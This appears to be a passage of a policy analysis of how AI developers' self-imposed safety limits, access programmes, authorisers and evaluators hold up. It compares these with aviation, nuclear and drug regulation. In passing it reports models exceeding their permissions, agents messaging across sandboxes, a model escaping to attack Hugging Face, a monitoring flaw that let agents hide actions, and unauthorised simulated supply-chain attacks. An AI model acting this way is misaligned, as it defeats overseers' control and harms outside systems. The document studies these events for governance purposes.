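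One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with such safeguards. Similar underlying capability had reached the public nine weeks after Glasswing began and about four months after training ended. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), an Anthropic manager said that the company had deliberately made the filters strict and that Fable would refuse some legitimate security work. Organisations that wanted the less restricted model had spent two months lobbying for it.

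In October, Anthropic opened applications much more widely. According to its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), customers on any paid plan can now apply for one of three levels of access, which cover Mythos and other models. Glasswing's members moved into one of these levels.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 named partners and more than 40 other organisations |
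| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 with filters |
| 6 October | Security professionals on any paid plan, if Anthropic approved them |

The levels of access also include "new models moving forward". A customer that qualified for Mythos 5.1 can therefore expect to use its successor, even if it is more dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new model scored 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic vets the customer and monitors how Mythos is used, but carrying over an approval does not involve checking whether the customer's security is good enough for the stronger model.

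### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI, by contrast, generally released a model to the public with safeguards first, then gave vetted security workers a version that refused fewer requests. In April, it expanded this programme from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber two weeks after the general version came out. OpenAI has never offered the public the version with fewer refusals.

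Daybreak, the wider programme that now includes this access, has had two tiers since August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, members of Daybreak Blue can use general models for defensive work such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red also covers more advanced defence and some offensive tasks. OpenAI introduced the tiers days after delaying Astra over its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

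OpenAI considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly when deciding whom to admit. These factors are sensible, but OpenAI does not say how it weighs them. A small company with a good purpose but mediocre security could pass or fail, and an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI would have made the same decision six months earlier.

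### Staged release or a widening exception

Anthropic has a good case that it carried out a staged release. It said in April that it wanted to deploy such models widely, but that safeguards had to come first. Fable 5 had safeguards, and Mythos Preview itself never went on general release. Anthropic also had a reason to admit more defenders, because it believed other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

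But, as with its later pause on general releases, Anthropic did not publish a test that the safeguards had to pass. On 2 June it said that nobody had built strong enough safeguards, and on 9 June it released Fable. Outsiders cannot tell whether its engineers had nearly finished them by 2 June or the company settled for weaker ones than it had wanted.

Fable and Mythos also need separate answers. Fable looks like a staged release, because Anthropic attached a new protection to the wider access. Access to Mythos with fewer safeguards looks more like an exception that widened. In June, a typical partner ran systems on which more than 100 million people depended. By October, an applicant needed a paid plan and Anthropic's approval. This may be the right policy, since small security teams also have flaws to fix, but Anthropic has not explained what it learned about the risk that justified such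 a change. (The US government has also had a say in who could use Mythos 5.)

OpenAI's programme is harder to judge as a staged release, because OpenAI never described fewer refusals for vetted users as a step towards fewer refusals for everyone. The question is whether vetting stays as strict while the programme grows and the models improve.

### Figures that would reveal drift

The simplest measure is the number of exceptions in force. That count should include people who gain access through an approved customer. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that approved security companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare can build OpenAI's cyber abilities into their own products, so one approval could give thousands of users access. Exceptions can also shrink over time, as those for methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, did.

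The refusal rate is the share of applications the authoriser turns down. Mulloy's was zero. A low rate is harmless if weak applicants know the criteria and don't apply, but a falling rate may mean the authoriser has stopped examining applications closely.

The length of each exception can mislead on its own. Every waiver of the launch constraint covered one flight, and no neonicotinoid permit could last longer than 120 days. Both looked temporary, and only the renewal rate would have shown that they were nearly permanent. For the shuttle's critical items, the waivers' age was more revealing, because many had gone ten years without a review.

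An invented example shows how the figures work together for an access programme in its first year.

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 400 |
| Approved | 40 | 380 |
| Refusal rate | 60% | 5% |
| Usual length of an approval | 3 months | 12 months |
| Share renewed when due | 50% | 98% |

Approvals have risen almost tenfold, although applications have only quadrupled. If the authoriser still refused 60%, it would have approved 160 applicants instead of 380. The other 220 might have better security than the first applicants, or the authoriser might have lowered its standard.

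An auditor could check whether the authoriser's standard has changed by taking 20 applications it refused in the first quarter, removing the names and dates, and mixing them in with new ones. If reviewers now approve 15 of the 20, the standard has changed. The authoriser should then be able to show what it has learned since that justifies the change, for example that its monitoring caught every customer who tried to misuse the model. If it can point only to a year without an attack, it is reasoning as NASA did when it treated the shuttle's safe returns after foam strikes as evidence that the strikes were not dangerous.

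Anthropic has published approximate numbers of Glasswing partners, but neither it nor OpenAI appears to publish how many applicants it refuses or approvals it renews. Both companies could release these totals without naming a customer or helping an attacker.

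## Who gives the authorisation, and under what deadline

Even a well-written limit fails if the authoriser cannot realistically refuse. Suppose a reviewer at an AI developer receives a 200-page safety case on Monday for a model that the company plans to launch on Friday. Her manager's bonus depends on the launch, and the colleagues who wrote the safety case also chose which test results to include. To refuse, she would have to find a serious fault within four days and then defend her decision to her manager.

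Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and drugs have all faced some of these pressures, and investigators have studied what happened in detail.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

An airline may not fly passengers in a new type of aircraft in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. The FAA lacks the engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees make findings on its behalf while they stay on the manufacturer's payroll. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this system, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 supervised them.

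Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reconstructed the approval in *Timeline of Activities Leading to the Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX 8* (2020). The FAA split the work into 87 certification plans. It first delegated 28 to Boeing's staff, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79. That year, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful but did not send the FAA any certification documents that explained the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the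 officials who decided how much training pilots needed told the inspector general that they did not.

According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House transport committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. He considered the outcome catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result but did not report it to the agency.

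The same report describes the pressure on them. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down new software. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one charged.

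A committee of experts appointed by the transport secretary nevertheless defended delegation in January 2020. It considered the system effective, and the FAA would probably struggle to hire enough specialists to replace it. AI regulators would have the same difficulty, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual representatives, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a penalty.

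### Forty-seven extra days at Davis-Besse

A regulator can be formally independent and still give too much weight to the applicant's costs. In early 2001, engineers found dangerous cracks in nozzles on the lid of an American nuclear reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, asked to wait until it stopped the reactor for refuelling in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, but then agreed to let it run until 16 February 2002.

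In March, workers found damage that neither side had considered in those talks. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining, about three eighths of an inch thick, was holding back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

In *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), the NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the extra weeks largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. He also thought the NRC had informally come to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before closing a plant. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected the criticism and said the staff had based their decision on safety.

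The staff had a technical case for the extra weeks, but it relied on what FirstEnergy had told them about earlier inspections. In 2006, the company's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC, and agreed to pay $28m. The staff could reasonably consider the downsides of a shutdown, since the public also needs electricity. But the plant already had a licence, so it could keep running unless the NRC stopped it, and that default favoured FirstEnergy when the evidence was poor.

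### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A deadline can affect even an authoriser who has no sympathy for the applicant. In return for the fees that drug companies began paying in 1992, the FDA promised to decide most applications within a fixed time, at first six months for urgent drugs and 12 for others. A drug was not automatically approved if the FDA missed the deadline, but the delay hurt the agency's record, which mattered because Congress had to renew the fees every five years.

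In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that after the law took effect, the FDA's approvals clustered in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at any other time.

| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
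|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal from the market for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| A new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stops selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is a large effect. For example, if 2% of the other drugs were later withdrawn, about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline would be withdrawn. The intervals are very wide because few drugs ran into such problems, so the true effect could be several times smaller or larger.

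In a letter to the journal, Clark Nardinelli and colleagues at the FDA disputed some of the data and reported that the differences were not statistically significant in their own analysis. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors but maintained that the association held. Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012).

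The study is observational, and reviews of drugs that raise difficult questions may take all the available time. But in that case, drugs approved after the deadline should also have had poor records, and those drugs were in the comparison group. The deadline probably explains at least part of the difference, though the size of its effect is uncertain.

A default limit eases this pressure because the authoriser can refuse a doubtful case without having to prove that deployment is dangerous. Starting the review period only when the application is complete also helps, because the applicant cannot use up the time by sending evidence late.

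### Testing before a launch

An AI developer usually sets its own deadline by choosing a launch date. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski, 2024) reported that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Unnamed sources said the company sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI admitted the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

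Cristina Criddle (2025) reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that testers who once had months now sometimes got only days. A GPT-4 tester told her that some dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Automation plausibly speeds up tests that the company already knows how to run, but it helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

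People who investigate after an incident can be just as short of time. OpenAI first gave researchers from METR and another non-profit two days on site to examine the Hugging Face attack, and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

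### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI once shared the power to approve releases with Microsoft. Microsoft's *AI Safety Policies*, published before the British government's 2023 AI summit, describes a joint Deployment Safety Board that was to review any model above capability thresholds the two companies had agreed on before its first release. On paper, this was close to a standing default limit. But both companies stood to gain from a release, since Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and wanted its models for products such as the Bing search engine.

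In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024) that the test had used the unreleased GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that any OpenAI model had been involved. After the article appeared, it confirmed that some of the tests had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Microsoft did not confirm Kokotajlo's further claim that the board did nothing to stop a wider release once it found out.

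*The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey that draws heavily on interviews, reports that an OpenAI director heard about the India test from an employee just after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Altman had also told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

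The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, was about whether the model needed the board's review. Hagey describes a memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent to the independent directors before they dismissed Altman that month. It included a message in which Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the review. When Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, he said he had not told Altman this.

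Sutskever confirmed under oath in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written the memo. He said that he got most of the screenshots from Murati and had relied in part on second-hand knowledge. His testimony does not settle whether Altman misled Murati or had misunderstood the lawyers.

Microsoft ran the India tests without asking the board, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo was about whether OpenAI had to ask. Nobody overruled a refusal by the board in either episode. Developers could reduce the risk of engineers bypassing the authoriser with a technical lock that stops them from connecting a new model to a public product until she enters her own key.

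### OpenAI's advisory group and its committee

Like Boeing's representatives, the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group work for the applicant, but they have less authority. A Boeing representative could make a finding on the FAA's behalf, whereas, according to OpenAI's 2025 framework update, the group only advises management on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

The Safety and Security Committee has stronger powers. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* gave it authority, together with the full board, to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with any safety concerns. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that the committee could require safeguards and halt releases. In safety and security decisions,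 the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, quotes testimony that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, gave in the Musk case in May 2026. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The testimony was sworn, but Kolter has an interest in showing that his committee works. Outsiders cannot calculate how often the committee objected without knowing how many models it reviewed.

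OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether each release needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee objects.

The committee's members are part-time, and the Not For Private Gain campaign found no public sign that the committee has its own staff. In September, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two newest members run businesses that are OpenAI customers. The campaign wants much stricter control of OpenAI, but the company could easily refute the point about staff by publishing how many people work for the committee.

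The committee's power over releases may also take effect too late. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of their cyber evaluations but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed that month. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these decisions before the attack.

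### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. It shelved the release in late September because the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do during internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

This is the clearest known case of OpenAI refusing to release a finished model. The launch was only weeks away, and the test results came from the company's own staff, who could have described them more favourably. It is not publicly clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the refusal, management acted on its own, or the committee insisted. The refusal cannot have been one of the two formal delays Kolter described, because he testified four months before it.

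If the committee forced the decision, OpenAI has an authoriser that can stop a launch against management's wishes. If management made the decision, it could decide differently about the next model.

Refusing was also easier than it might have been, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and already had a new model to sell. It had also just halted training of its most capable models because one had gained access to the internet, and another incident of a model exceeding its permissions would have been very damaging. A refusal would be stronger evidence that the limit works if it came when a rival was ahead and the public was paying less attention.

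### Evaluators inside the company

A committee of part-time directors depends on what the company tells it. Outside evaluators working inside the company could give the committee a second source of information. In September 2026, Altman promised such evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had made a similar commitment.

An earlier trial suggests that outside evaluators can find real problems. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to study how it monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they did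 not verify this.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | An important restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement to have substantive talks with staff who are not on an approved list |
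| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run, not the broad survey that METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | May not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators will see far more than an outside tester normally does. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, and ITPro lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the things evaluators may see. But Transluce's access is not "employee-like", according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and any request for more access. Transluce will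 report publicly which requests OpenAI refuses.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

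The Hugging Face case supports Von Arx. A team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents in separate sandboxes were exchanging messages, but the company did not understand how important this was. An evaluator who could read staff discussions might have come across the team's observation, while one who could speak only to approved staff would have needed to know whom to ask.

Staff may also be afraid to talk. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders on safety. Fair or not, the dismissals may make other employees more careful about what they tell an evaluator. All three consider the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

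### Who pays, and what evaluators may publish

Transluce accepts no fee from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI does cover the computing costs and provide equipment and a workspace. Transluce also hopes to return in early 2027 for a larger assessment, and the two sides have not settled the details, so it still has a reason to avoid a quarrel with OpenAI.

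Mowshowitz points out that Goodfire is closer to a contractor. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5bn and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an authoriser should not count it as an independent opinion.

Publication rules have loosened somewhat since the summer. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce can now explain how redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

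Transluce's restriction on internal models matters more for a release decision. If Transluce found in December that OpenAI's tests fail to detect deception in an unreleased model, it would not be allowed to tell the public. But it would send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and could raise concerns there directly. The committee could then learn about a problem that management had missed or played down.

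### No power to block a release

None of the published terms lets an evaluator block a release. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so an evaluator might never learn that OpenAI had skipped a required review of a model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such programmes may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

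Letting an evaluator veto a launch would have disadvantages too, because OpenAI would have more reason to restrict the evaluator's access or choose a lenient one. The evaluator would also have to judge how much risk the public should accept, which its technical expertise does not qualify it to do. It seems better for evaluators to establish the facts and for an authoriser with public duties to decide, but the authoriser would need their findings before the launch.

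GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. OpenAI's pilots provide a route for escalation but are not continuous. Transluce planned to start in early December and finish in mid-January. Transluce's published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for its report, so OpenAI could release a model under study before the committee has read the findings.

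## Rewriting the limit when it binds

A developer that writes its own limit can also change it. If the limit would delay a launch, the developer can publish a new version first instead of seeking an exception or a lenient authoriser. Sometimes this is the right thing to do, because people often notice that a rule is badly written only when they first have to apply it. A change shortly before a launch is therefore suspicious, but it does not prove that the developer gave in to commercial pressure.

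To tell whether a company had good reason to loosen a rule or was just weakening it, an outsider needs to know what the company had learned, who reviewed the change, and whether the rule had ever applied before then.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set safeguards for each level. If its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It might loosen the restrictions substantially in one emergency, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was close to causing a global catastrophe, but not because of an ordinary commercial rival.

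In the second version, of October 2024, Anthropic went further and wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

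The next loosening came much closer to a launch. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic revised its policy to narrow the ASL-3 security standard's coverage of insiders. The standard required Anthropic to protect a model's weights against most attackers, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied the standard. Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against employees with any access to the systems that process them. Anthropic said it would still use strong controls against most insider theft, and that only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state were out of scope.

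The old wording may have required more than any AI company could deliver, since it is hard to lock engineers out of the servers they run. But Anthropic published no evidence that insiders had become less dangerous. By the definitions used here, the change was erosion, though of a small part of the standard. Anthropic could have kept the old wording and announced that Opus 4 did not fully meet it. That would have embarrassed the company somewhat but shown the public exactly where the protection fell short.

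Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the central promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer, an AI newsletter, headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's reasons included the ambiguity of its tests and the collective action problem that also shapes its current policy. It added that governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped when it wrote the first policy, and that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the security requirements at the highest levels.

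Some of this was new in 2026, but none of it suggests that a highly capable model without adequate safeguards is less dangerous than Anthropic had thought in 2023. Ambiguous tests are a reason for more caution. Competition wasn't new, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. Anthropic had mostly learned that keeping the promise would require more sacrifice and achieve less than it had expected.

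The timing supports the critics. Less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which it placed in a "gray zone" near its research threshold, and it finished training its first Mythos-class model that same month, so the promise to pause was about to matter. The promise is not publicly known to have stopped any model in the 29 months it was in force.

Anthropic's best defence is that it made the change openly. A company that expects to break a promise misleads employees and officials by leaving it in the policy, and NASA granted thousands of waivers for rules it kept but could not meet. The new policy also added regular risk reports. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust were the only formal check on the change, and nobody outside Anthropic could hold it to the promise. The company has since paused general releases voluntarily, so it can still stop without the promise,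 but only if its leaders choose to.

### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI set its first limit in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk, before and after adding safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's autonomy. It could deploy a model only if the rating with safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was "high" or below.

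In April 2025, OpenAI replaced these rules with the version still in force.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Only if the risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Developing a Critical model | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to "high" | Not until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
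| Critical cyber ability | Can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Persuasion | Covered | Removed |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors verify test results | Outsiders test models if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards |

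Some of the changes made the framework stricter. A model could meet the new definition of Critical cyber ability much sooner than the old one, which might never have applied because hardly any model could break into all software.

OpenAI also had a good reason to stop scoring models after adding safeguards. It called the old method, which repeated the same capability tests on the protected model, "flawed". A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests can fail such a test and still have abilities that an attacker who gets past the refusals can use. Testing each safeguard separately addresses this problem, so the change of method was a revision. But the new standard is vaguer, because people can disagree more easily about whether OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" a risk than about whether a model scored "medium".

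The case for dropping persuasion was weaker. OpenAI argued that persuasion risks needed a society-wide response and did not fit its definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz replied that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. He pointed to the old definition of Critical persuasion, an ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI did not claim to have found models less persuasive than it had feared.

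The clause about rivals sets other conditions besides requiring that overall risk not rise. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly announce that it is adjusting its own safeguards, keep them stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

But OpenAI can take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The group could conclude that a release adds little danger because a similar model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce that as an adjustment.

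OpenAI also made the framework easier to change. In the 2023 version, a team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. In the 2025 version, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the framework doesn't explicitly require anyone to write down the evidence against a change. In both versions, the chief executive or their appointee makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

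OpenAI introduced the new version shortly before it was needed. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its best models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but that it was "on the cusp" of models that could. By June, it was preparing for models that approached the High threshold in biology. So the old bar on release had probably never held back a model before OpenAI replaced it.

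The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to a Critical model. The framework instead required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified the safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. This was a sensible way to leave a gap, because the default was to stop.

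### Four weeks in August

The gap began to matter on 7 August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The evidence came from tests over the previous few days.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or announced |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical cyber ability and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
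| 18 August | Had paused some training for two weeks, was holding back its largest run, and would change its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations |

OpenAI's 2023 framework gave an example close to this situation, in which staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity within six months. The company stops training the model until safeguards are ready, and outside auditors confirm that they work before the model can cross the threshold. With Astra, the warning came from tests of a model that already existed, which meant that much of the time to prepare had passed.

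OpenAI did slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of Astra tasks stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety and alignment work. Other Astra training continued because it already met the new requirements.

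The attack on Hugging Face partly explains this caution. Astra was not involved, but the attack had shown that OpenAI could misjudge a model's abilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

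By 1 September, there was strong evidence that Astra was dangerous. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

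OpenAI released the model in stages. On the day of the Critical rating, it would not give a date for general availability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI gave access to a limited number of organisations, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to follow within days, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. The public version refuses advanced tasks such as writing a working attack to demonstrate a flaw.

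### Did the Astra release follow the framework?

At the Critical level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". It also required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk during development and at release. OpenAI expected to update the framework first.

OpenAI says it met the requirement for release and published some evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests that tried to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made five would have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and OpenAI had further defences, including filters and account monitoring. The figures show a large improvement, but not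 that the remaining risk is small enough, because OpenAI has never said how small it must be.

The evidence on whether Astra would attack on its own initiative is mixed. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks that they could shortcut by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rates at 29.2% and 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The two sets of tests covered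 different situations, so both results can be right. The institute's findings became public on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's decision-makers had seen them.

OpenAI reinterpreted the requirement to halt. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped on 7 August, because OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI stopped only the work that did not meet its new controls. It could reply that the halt applied only once it had rated the model Critical, and that by then it had specified the safeguards, which its posts describe in some detail.

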